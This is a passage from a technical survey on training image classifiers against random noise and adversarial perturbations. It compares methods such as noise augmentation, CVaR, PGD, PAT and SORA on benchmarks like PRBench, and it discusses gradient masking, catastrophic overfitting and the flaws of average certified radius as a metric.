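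## Which protects better against noise, noise-based or adversarial training?

In PRBench, a benchmark of 229 trained networks, adversarially trained networks scored higher under noise than networks trained on noise. This is surprising because adversarial training, like certified training, prepares a network for the worst change to its input, which random noise almost never produces.

That result depends heavily on the scoring, which leaves out images that a network gets wrong without noise. If we count those images, training on noise does better at low noise levels. At high levels, which method does better depends on the data set, the architecture and the noise used in training.

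### Noise-based objectives since 2016

Zheng, Song and colleagues introduced stability training in 2016 to help networks cope with harmless distortions such as JPEG compression. It minimises

$$L(x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $p$ is the network's list of class probabilities, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The label appears only in the loss on the clean image. TRADES later used the same form with an attack in place of the noise.

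In 2021, Wang, Webb and Rainforth proposed minimising the statistically robust risk, which is the loss averaged over the data and the noise. In practice this is noise augmentation. Zhang and colleagues implement it in PRBench by adding one uniform random perturbation to each training image.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a compromise between average-case and worst-case training. The method allows errors on a small fraction $\rho$ of the random perturbations of each image, and trains on CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$. For each image, the algorithm draws noisy copies, adjusts the CVaR threshold in a few gradient steps, and then updates the weights using only the copies whose loss exceeds the threshold.

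AT-PR, from 2025, combines noise-based and adversarial training. According to PRBench, it runs PGD from several starting points to find a few adversarial examples for each image. It then estimates how far each example can move before the model classifies it correctly, and trains on the one with the widest region of errors around it. Removing wide regions is meant to reduce the share of perturbations that cause errors.

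In a linear model, though, the width of that region is the distance past the decision boundary, so the example with the widest region is the one furthest past the boundary, which ordinary adversarial training would also pick. This may be why AT-PR's results are so similar to those of PGD training.

### The case for CVaR training

Robey and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for tolerating a few failures. One assumes that the data form two Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions and that the perturbations are uniform in an l2 ball. If the classifier may fail on any fixed nonzero fraction $\rho$ of perturbations, the best linear classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible clean error by an amount of order $1/\sqrt d$. If no failures are allowed, the excess doesn't shrink as $d$ grows.

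Random perturbations barely move the input in any one direction, as in the linear example. In 3,072 dimensions, 99% of the points in a ball of radius $r$ lie less than $0.042r$ from the centre along a given direction. Tolerating a 1% failure rate therefore makes the radius that matters about 24 times smaller.

The theorem shows that noise is easy to withstand in high dimensions, but not that CVaR training helps. When the two classes are equally common, Robey and colleagues' formulas give the same linear classifier whether one trains for clean accuracy, robustness to noise or worst-case robustness.

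The other argument is that adversarial learning can need more training examples. For any tolerance $\rho_0$ below one half, there is a set of classifiers for which adversarial learning needs a number of examples proportional to $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$, while ordinary learning and probabilistically robust learning with tolerance $\rho_0$ need only a fixed number. But $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$ is less than 7 for a tolerance of 1% and only about 20 for one in a million. The theorem also concerns specially constructed classifiers, so it gives little indication of how many images a neural network needs.

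The experiments are more persuasive. Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested each image with 100 uniform perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under noise | Images correct on at least 99% of noisy copies | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Noise augmentation | 94.21% | 91.15% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
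| PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| TRADES | 80.42% | 80.25% | 78.65% | 48.54% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Robey and colleagues found that CVaR training almost eliminated the loss of accuracy under noise and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. On the strict 99% criterion, it beat the best adversarial method they tested by 5.7 points. It beat the same method by 2.6 points on SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers, and nearly matched PGD training on MNIST. It gave no protection against attacks on CIFAR-10. Lowering $\rho$ raised accuracy under attack but reduced clean accuracy.

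The weak point of the comparison is the noise augmentation baseline, which does no better than ordinary training even under the kind of noise used in its training. In PRBench, by contrast, noise augmentation helps and beats CVaR training.

### The PRBench comparison

PRBench (November 2025) covers 13 training methods, 10 architectures and seven data sets, from MNIST to a 50-class subset of ImageNet. For every data set except MNIST, adversarial training used an l-infinity radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) with 10 PGD steps. The noise-based methods trained on perturbations within the same radius, and CVaR training used 20 noisy copies per image. Zhang and colleagues tested each network with four attacks and with 100 random perturbations per image at radii from 0.03 to 0.12.

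The main results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform test noise, were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Probabilistic robustness, 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, 0.1 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 61.65% | 0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 82.32% | 0% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 98.67% | 78.62% | 0% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 97.01% | 44.01% | 160 |
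| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 96.59% | 46.34% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 99.55% | 96.33% | 48.99% | 25 |

At radius 0.1, PGD training scores 14 points higher than training with uniform noise. CVaR training takes 20 times as long as uniform-noise training and does worse in every column where the two differ. It reached 33% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but its accuracy fell to zero under AutoAttack and under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the PGD figure overstated its robustness.

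Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also produces probabilistic robustness, while training on noise doesn't produce adversarial robustness. They cautiously suggest that separate noise-based methods may be largely unnecessary in practice.

The linear model explains why adversarial training protects so well against heavy noise. Suppose the model has 3,072 weights of equal size. An attack that changes every input value by 8/255 lowers the margin by about 1.74 times the l2 norm of the weights. Uniform noise of radius 0.1 typically shifts the margin by only 0.058 times that norm, because most of its effects cancel. A model trained to withstand the attack thus has about 30 times the margin it needs for the noise. In contrast, training on uniform noise of radius 8/255 exposes a network only to shifts about a third as large as those in the test.

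### Is noise robustness really free?

PRBench measures probabilistic robustness only on images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The PGD-trained network misclassifies 16.17% of clean images, but these errors do not lower its robustness score.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left misclassified images out of PRBench's measure. They argue that Robey and colleagues were wrong to include them in their code, since a network that is "robustly wrong" isn't robust in any useful sense. But Robey and colleagues' formula compares each noisy prediction with the correct label, so an image that stays wrong counts as a failure. Their measure gives the share of all images that the network reliably classifies correctly under noise, whereas PRBench gives the chance that noise leaves a correct prediction correct.

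Multiplying PRBench's scores by clean accuracy converts them from shares of correctly classified images to shares of all images. For PGD training, 98.01% of correctly classified images meet the 99% criterion and clean accuracy is 83.83%, which gives 82.2% of all images. This closely matches the 82.32% that Robey and colleagues measured directly.

The same multiplication gives approximate accuracy under noise for all images. PRBench doesn't report these products, which slightly understate the true values because noise occasionally corrects a wrong prediction. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform test noise, they are:

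| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

At radius 0.03, about the training radius, PGD training is almost ten points worse than uniform noise and nine points worse than ordinary training. At 0.1 it leads uniform noise by 3.5 points, not 14. For the 99% criterion at radius 0.03, the multiplication gives 89.4% for uniform noise, 85.2% for ordinary training and 83.2% for CVaR training. Uniform noise augmentation therefore reached about the level that Robey and colleagues reported for CVaR, in a twentieth of the training time.

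Training on Gaussian noise worked much better than training on uniform noise at the larger radii. It beat PGD training by five points at 0.1 and tied with it at 0.12. This may be partly because PRBench's Gaussian noise is stronger at the same nominal radius. At 0.12, an ordinary network's probabilistic robustness is 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 47.07% under uniform noise. No network in the CIFAR-10 comparison was trained on noise of radius 0.1 or 0.12, although anyone expecting such noise would have an obvious reason to do so.

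PGD training still has an advantage when the test noise is Gaussian. At a nominal radius of 0.12, its accuracy over all images is 76.7%, compared with 65.8% for training on Gaussian noise.

Zhang and colleagues created the KL-PGD variant for the benchmark. Like TRADES, it finds perturbations by maximising the KL divergence from the clean output, and it then trains on them with cross-entropy. Its clean accuracy was 87.55%, almost four points above PGD training, and it had the best accuracy over all images at 0.12. If a network must also withstand attacks, KL-PGD looks like a better compromise than AT-PR, which takes six times as long to train.

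The ranking depends on the data set and the architecture. At radius 0.03, uniform noise beats PGD training over all images in every experiment on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet. At 0.1, PGD training wins for all the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but uniform noise wins on SVHN and TinyImageNet. Uniform noise also wins for all five transformers, which PRBench tested on CIFAR-10 starting from pre-trained weights. With ViT-B, for example, it gives 90.7%, compared with 85.5% for PGD training. Even ordinary training beats PGD training for these transformers at that radius, so the evidence for adversarial training as a defence against noise comes mainly from small convolutional networks.

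### The smaller generalisation gap

A robust network may do much better on its training images than on new ones. In PRBench, the gap between training and test images in probabilistic robustness at radius 0.03 was 11.40 points for PGD training, 6.24 for ordinary training, 4.83 for uniform noise and 3.90 for CVaR. PRBench can't have calculated these gaps with the same measure as the scores, because the PGD-trained network scored 99.63% on test images, and adding 11.40 points would give it 111% on training images. The gaps presumably include images that the networks misclassify even without noise, so they partly reflect the ordinary gap in clean accuracy.

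Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by how smoothly each loss changes with the weights. A loss is smooth in their sense if a small change in the weights can change its gradient only slightly. The worst-case loss isn't, because a tiny weight change can make a different perturbation the worst one, and the gradient then jumps. If $\eta$ is the largest possible jump, their bound on the generalisation gap is

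$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{2G^2 + nG\eta}{\beta(n-1)}\,T$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $T$ the number of training steps, $G$ the largest size of the gradient and $\beta$ the smoothness constant. Without jumps, the bound shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. With them, it never falls below $G\eta T/\beta$, however much data there is, and in PRBench's formula $\eta$ grows with the radius of the attack.

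Averaging a smooth loss over noise gives another smooth loss, so $\eta$ is zero for noise augmentation. PRBench states that CVaR is smooth as well, but Cevher's example shows that this is false in general. The loss in that example, $\theta\delta$, is smooth in $\theta$. If $\delta$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the average loss is zero for every $\theta$, but the average over the worst tenth of perturbations is $0.9|\theta|$, whose slope jumps from −0.9 to 0.9 at $\theta = 0$. CVaR training still had the smallest gap in the table, so something other than smoothness must have contributed.

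The bound is also very loose for adversarial training. Its formula for $\eta$ stays above zero even at a radius of zero, where adversarial training is the same as ordinary training. The bound assumes that the network's gradients change smoothly, which rules out ReLU. It also assumes that the learning rate falls in proportion to the number of steps, but PRBench kept the rate constant for 75 epochs.

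A small gap isn't always a good sign either. With ordinary training, the gap falls from 6.24 points at radius 0.03 to 2.94 at radius 0.1, because heavy noise also causes many errors on the training images.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

The newest method, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (PAT, September 2026), uses adversarial examples to make networks robust to noise. Its lower bound on probabilistic robustness is a constant minus the scaled average loss under noise, so maximising that bound exactly would be the same as noise augmentation.

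Only images that the noise can reach affect the objective. The objective is the KL divergence between the noise distribution and the high-loss distribution, minus $\log Z$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the high-loss probabilities add up to one. The KL divergence contains the same $\log Z$ term with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. This undermines Zhang and colleagues' interpretation of the $\log Z$ term as a regulariser that limits the network's vulnerability over all possible images.

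PAT behaves differently in practice because it draws only one adversarial example per image and gives the examples in a batch almost equal importance weights. Zhang and colleagues work out what this version would optimise with large batches and perfect sampling. Apart from a very slight reweighting of the images, it is

$$R_\lambda = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\lambda L}\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.42 - 0.001 = 0.419$$

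where $p$ is the distribution of the noise around an image and $L$ is the loss. The value of $\lambda$ is the strength with which the sampler favours high losses, 0.42, minus the exponent in the importance weights, 0.001.

$R_\lambda$ approaches the average loss as $\lambda$ approaches zero and the largest loss as $\lambda$ grows. For the ten sorted losses used earlier to illustrate CVaR, the average is 0.81 and the largest is 4.0, while $R_\lambda$ is 1.18. Under $R_\lambda$, the largest loss supplies about 33% of the gradient, compared with 10% under plain averaging, so the batch-level shortcut shifts noise augmentation towards the worst case. The lower bound still holds for this objective, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it is tightest at $\lambda = 0$, where the objective is plain noise augmentation.

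Even this description assumes that the sampler works as intended. PAT uses Langevin dynamics, which alternates gradient steps on the image with small random changes. With PAT's step size of 0.3, the random changes would need a standard deviation of about 0.77 to sample the intended distribution, and the experiments use 0.001. With so little randomness, the procedure mostly just climbs to a peak of

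$$0.42\,L(x') - 0.3\,\|x'-x\|^2$$

This is essentially the penalised attack in Sinha and colleagues' distributional training, with $\gamma$ about 0.71. So PAT as implemented is closer to adversarial training with an l2 penalty than to any average over noise.

That would account for its results. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues report:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Probabilistic robustness, 0.1 | Probabilistic robustness, 0.2 | Accuracy under PGD |
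|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 49.82% | 16.36% | 0% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 95.26% | 77.03% | 45.80% |
| Clean logit pairing | 83.23% | 95.37% | 78.77% | 44.11% |
| PAT | 82.44% | 95.53% | 80.62% | 32.53% |

PAT scores 3.6 points higher than PGD training at the largest noise scale but 13.3 points lower under attack. In the linear model, survival under noise depends on the l2 norm of the weights, while the l-infinity attack used in the test exploits the sum of their absolute values. Training against an attack with an l2 penalty should therefore help more against noise and less against the l-infinity attack. Ordinary adversarial training with an l2 radius would help check this explanation, but the paper doesn't include it.

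PAT's lead over other methods is small. The scores also exceed clean accuracy, so they must leave out misclassified images. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives PAT 66.5% at scale 0.2, compared with 65.6% for clean logit pairing and 63.2% for PGD training. At scale 0.1, clean logit pairing is slightly ahead, with 79.4% to PAT's 78.8%.

Zhang and colleagues credit some of the improvement to the importance weights, but the ablations don't support this. Adding the weights to PGD training raised probabilistic robustness at scale 0.2 by 3.2 points for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 but lowered it by 1.1 points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With single-step training of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, adding them raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 42.63%. Single-step training is prone to sudden collapse, and weights this close to uniform are unlikely to prevent it reliably. The more likely explanation is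 that results vary a lot from one run to the next.

The comparison also lacks the most relevant baseline, noise augmentation, which PAT's theory recommends. PAT takes about seven minutes per epoch on CIFAR-10 because each example needs 100 Langevin steps. Noise augmentation needs none, and in PRBench it took no longer than ordinary training.

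## Does a measure still track robustness once it has been optimised?

Training a network on a robustness measure can improve that measure without making the network harder to fool. In PRBench, for example, CVaR training reached 33% accuracy under PGD but 0% under AutoAttack. Such gaps have several causes, and a test that detects one cause can miss another.

An early warning came from the 2016 fine-tuning experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which training on one algorithm's errors helped mainly by that algorithm's own count. The older algorithm is by Szegedy and colleagues, and the newer one, which finds more errors, is their own. The figures are the shares of test digits with an error within 20 of 255 grey levels per pixel:

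| Network | Errors found by the older algorithm | Errors found by the newer algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on the older algorithm's errors | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on the newer algorithm's errors | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Training on the newer algorithm's errors helped by both measures, but the reduction was again larger under the algorithm used for training, at 30% compared with 15%. Some tests find almost no errors. The single-step attack FGSM, for example, found only one in the original network among 10,000 test images.

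### Gradient masking

Attacks such as PGD follow the input gradient. If that gradient is zero, random or misleading, the attack fails even when there are errors nearby. This is called gradient masking.

This can happen in the linear example if we multiply the weights and the offset by 60. The margin becomes 120, but the nearest error is still 0.5 away. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the margin is now about $8\times10^{-53}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD on the loss never moves. An attack that follows the gradient of the margin, which has size 240, reaches the boundary easily.

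Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 papers. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some used operations without a useful derivative, some made random changes to the input or the network, and some ran such long computations that gradients vanished or exploded. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

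Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel almost never changes the row, so the gradient is zero, as it is for an error count. Athalye and colleagues got around this with an attack that leaves the forward pass unchanged but uses a surrogate in the backward pass, with ramps in place of the encoding's jumps. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had appeared to give 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of radius 0.031. The attack cut this to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone.

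Attacks on random defences averaged the gradient over several random draws. Ten draws per step were enough to reduce accuracy to 0% on a network that randomly switches off neurons.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner couldn't break the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, so training on worst-case inputs found by search doesn't have to mask gradients. A valid certificate avoids the problem of masked gradients because it doesn't depend on an attack failing.

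The seven broken defences masked gradients by design, but training can also mask gradients in an ordinary network. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested NuAT, a single-step method that adds a smoothness penalty, with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The trained network's accuracy was 56.08% under FGSM, 29.37% under 10-step PGD and 7.13% under AutoAttack, so testing only with FGSM and PGD would have overstated its robustness at least fourfold.

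### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attack may change the image without limit.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger radius hardly lowers accuracy.

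Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Adversarial images made for a different network lowered the accuracy of the network using thermometer encoding to 67%, while the direct attack in the original paper left it at 80%. But a network can mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs, so passing these checks doesn't prove that an attack works.

They also call for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. If the defence then changes, the attack has to change too. For a network trained on a new measure, the attacker should know the measure and look for inputs where the measure is high but the prediction is wrong.

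How one combines several attacks also matters. Suppose one attack fools the model on half the images and another fools it on the other half. Accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but 0% if an image counts as correct only when the model withstands both.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks in this way. Two are versions of APGD, one searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and one, Square Attack, uses no gradients. The settings are fixed, which makes results from different papers easier to compare. But a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so AutoAttack is a minimum standard and doesn't replace an adaptive attack.

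### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with FGSM takes much less computation than with PGD because it needs only one attack step per image, but it can fail within a single epoch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have mistaken this failure for a sudden improvement.

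FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear over the perturbation set, meaning its gradient is the same throughout. The loss is nearly linear early in training. But training lowers the loss only at the point where the FGSM step lands, so the network can learn to do well there and badly at smaller steps in the same direction. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. Under FGSM, their FGSM-trained network was 91.33% accurate at a radius of 5/255 but only 38.17% accurate at the smaller radius of 3/255. Under PGD, its accuracy was below 0.2% at both radii.

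Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the loss of linearity with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its perturbation set. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 as the network collapsed. The same thing happened in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

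A network whose accuracy under adversarial attack has collapsed can still be robust to noise. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 had 0.01% accuracy under PGD. Its probabilistic robustness at noise scale 0.1 was 88.88%, compared with 49.82% for ordinary training. The improvement remains when misclassified images are counted as failures, with figures of about 77% and 47%.

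One possible explanation is that after the collapse, gradients at neighbouring points are nearly perpendicular, so the FGSM perturbation is close to a random pattern of pluses and minuses. Training on it would then resemble noise augmentation, which also protects against noise but not attacks. However, FGSM training doesn't reliably protect against noise. For a Wide ResNet at noise scale 0.2, it scored 21.04%, only slightly more than the 20.85% for ordinary training.

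### Keeping the gradient aligned

An early remedy was to start the FGSM step from a random point in the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbations shorter, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. Its inventors had thought it helped by making the perturbations more varied. With early stopping in both cases, plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The random start also only postpones the problem to larger radii, and accuracy was back to 0% at a radius of 10/255.

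Their own method, GradAlign, adds a penalty on misalignment to FGSM training:

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\ \nabla L(x+\eta)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a random change within the radius. This is not a robustness measure in itself. Every linear model has perfect alignment, however close its boundary is. The penalty only keeps the loss straight enough for the single step to find bad perturbations, and FGSM training does the rest.

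With GradAlign, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 didn't collapse even at a radius of 32/255, or when run for 200 epochs. But the penalty requires double backpropagation, which made training about three times slower. Adding noise to the training images may have a similar effect with less computation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that it increases local linearity, while the common augmentations CutMix, Cutout and Mixup do not.

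GradAlign was also less reliable on other data. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, and the best gave 8.65% accuracy under PGD.

### SORA

Their own method, SORA, changes the length of the attack step instead of adding a penalty. Let $g$ be the input gradient at the random starting point, $p$ the signs of its entries, and $g'$ the gradient at the perturbed image. The ratio

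$$v = \frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

is the share of the initial slope that remains at the end of the step. It is 1 if the loss is linear, 0 if the step has reached a peak, and negative if the step has gone past one. SORA then sets the maximum step to

$$\min\left(2r,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right)$$

or simply to $2r$ if $v$ is 1 or more. At a radius $r$ of 8/255, the step has its full length of 16/255 whenever $v$ is above about 0.68. At $v=0$ it shrinks to about 5/255. Each pixel moves by a random fraction of this step, so the average move at full length is 8/255.

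The calculation adds very little computation because FGSM training already computes $g$ for the attack, and the backward pass that updates the weights can supply $g'$. SORA keeps a running average of $v$ and uses it for the next batch, on the assumption that the weights have hardly changed.

The same two gradients also provide an early warning through PertAlign, which Teymourian and colleagues define as the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $g'$. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Gradient alignment fell at the same time but takes extra computation to track.

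They compared single-step methods on a ResNet-18 variant, using a radius of 8/255 and AutoAttack. N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the step, and Free AT uses each backward pass to update both the image and the weights:

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | AutoAttack | PathMNIST: clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.80% | 0.00% | 36.54% | 0.42% |
| GradAlign | 82.40% | 42.49% | 45.71% | 0.77% |
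| N-FGSM | 79.05% | 43.95% | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| Free AT | 77.53% | 42.23% | 70.35% | 31.62% |
| SORA | 79.90% | 43.83% | 84.88% | 35.54% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with ten PGD steps reached 46.15%. SORA scored 2.3 points lower but needs only two backward passes per batch instead of 11. On PathMNIST, several methods that looked sound on CIFAR-10 collapsed, and SORA did best.

SORA also has weaknesses. With a Wide ResNet on TinyImageNet, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.31%, compared with 16.58% for N-FGSM, although its clean accuracy was six points higher. SORA's results also depend more on its fixed settings than the emphasis on avoiding tuning suggests. On PathMNIST, raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 cut its accuracy under PGD from 45.56% to 19.90%. A shorter step raised N-FGSM's accuracy there from 18.84% to 37.08%, but the same setting lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10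 by nine points.

The results also cast doubt on Teymourian and colleagues' argument that varied perturbations are important for preventing collapse. Removing the random fraction for each pixel lowered PGD accuracy only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive step length lowered it to 17.23%. This fits the earlier finding that preventing collapse depends on whether the step finds a bad perturbation, not on how varied the steps are.

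### Robust overfitting

Even when the attack works properly throughout, long training can cause robust overfitting, in which test accuracy under attack declines late in training. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter drew attention to this in 2020. The worst-case loss on the training images keeps falling, so it still measures robustness on those images accurately but no longer predicts robustness on others.

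The size of the effect depends on the attack used for testing. In the comparison by Robey and colleagues, networks trained with PGD lost more than six points under one attack and less than two under another.

Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting seem to be separate problems. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness during training, but training for more than 30 epochs still slightly lowered robustness on test images.

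The usual remedy, recommended by Rice and colleagues, is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when the network performed best. That point must be chosen on held-out images, because choosing it on the test images would inflate the result. Another remedy is to average the weights over many training steps. Early stopping works poorly against catastrophic overfitting because it ends training too soon. Plain FGSM with early stopping reached 36.35% accuracy under PGD, nine percentage points less than with the slightly shorter step.

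### The trouble with average certified radius

A certificate can't overstate a network's robustness if the calculation is sound, but a summary of many certificates can mislead. Researchers often compare methods for randomised smoothing by their average certified radius over the test images, counting misclassified images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed ten papers that claimed the best results with a customised model. Seven of them based the claim on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

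They prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an average radius as large as one likes. Noise never changes its vote, so its certified radius is limited only by the number of votes. Suppose there are two equally common classes and the noise has standard deviation 1. The constant classifier is right on half the images. Sun and colleagues compare it with a classifier that gets every image right, with a vote share of 90%:

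| Votes per image | Constant classifier | Classifier with 90% of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of votes grows. With the usual 100,000 votes, the constant classifier, which ignores its input, scores better on this metric (about 1.9) than the classifier that is right about every image (at most 1.28).

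This happens because $\Phi^{-1}$ is steep near 1. Raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much radius as raising another's from 0 to 76%. An image with less than half the votes contributes nothing, so small improvements to it don't count.

To show how far this can go, they modified noise augmentation to favour easy images. Partway through training, their method discards images with a low vote share. It then samples the remaining images more often if their certified radius is large. Finally, it replaces harmless noise vectors with others of the same length that cause errors, which gives the network something to learn from images it already classifies well. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, where CAT-RS is the best earlier method:

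| Training | Average radius | Certified at radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 57.4% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The average radius rises down the table while accuracy at radius 0 falls by more than nine points. The bias toward easy images also appears during training. The average gradient from easy images was 0.45 times as large as that from hard ones with noise augmentation, and 4.28 times as large with CAT-RS.

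Discarding hard images isn't the main reason for the lost accuracy. At a noise level of 0.25, discarding alone left accuracy at radius 0 almost unchanged (81.2% instead of 81.3%) and improved it at every larger radius tested, while adversarial noise alone lowered accuracy at radius 0 to 76.7%. At a noise level of 1, however, discarding lowered accuracy by almost five points. A higher average radius can still reflect a real gain, since these methods certify many more images at large radii, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They are the better choice for someone who needs protection at radius 1.5.

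The choice of baseline also matters. In MACER's original tests at a noise level of 0.25, its average radius was 34% higher than noise augmentation's, and it certified more images at radius 0. When Sun and colleagues gave noise augmentation four noisy copies per image, as newer methods use, MACER's lead in average radius shrank to 9%, and noise augmentation certified more images at radius 0 (81.3% against 78.7%).

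They recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius, using the best noise level for that radius. If people will certify the network with different numbers of votes, they suggest publishing the whole distribution of vote shares, estimated from about 100,000 votes per image. One network is better than another if more of its images reach every vote share from one half to 1.

### Testing a new differentiable measure

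An evaluation should measure the original property rather than its differentiable substitute. For probabilistic robustness, it should count wrong predictions on fresh noise, over all test images and at several noise levels. For adversarial robustness, it should run AutoAttack and an adaptive attack aimed at the new objective, and count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under both. For certified robustness, it should use a sound verifier and plot certified accuracy against radius. Even a method meant only for noise should be tested under attack, because the collapsed FGSM network would otherwise look like a success.

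An evaluation should include attack radii smaller than the training radius, where epsilon overfitting shows up, and radii large enough to reduce accuracy to zero. It should also report clean accuracy with every result.

Several runs are also necessary. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained using FGSM with a random start averaged 14.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 20.01 points. This is consistent with three runs in which two fell to 0% and one reached about 42%. In that case, anyone who trained only once could have reported either 0% or 42%. The results for each run should include accuracy at the end of training as well as the best accuracy on held-out images, and at least one data set should not be used to choose the settings.

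The comparison should include noise augmentation and PGD training, both tuned as carefully as the new method and given a similar amount of computation. Two quick checks can expose a faulty measure before training. One is to double the weights and offsets of a network's last layer, as in the linear example, and see whether the measure improves. The other is to score a classifier that always gives the same answer.

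## What does robust training cost in accuracy, computation and data?

Networks that resist attacks usually make more mistakes on undisturbed images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. For l-infinity attacks of the usual sizes, the robust networks' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the ordinary networks are only approximate matches. With exact matches alone, the CIFAR-100 gap is 14.0 points and the other two barely change.

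Robust training also takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and needs more data. On CIFAR-10, extra data and computation have recovered much of the accuracy lost to robust training.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

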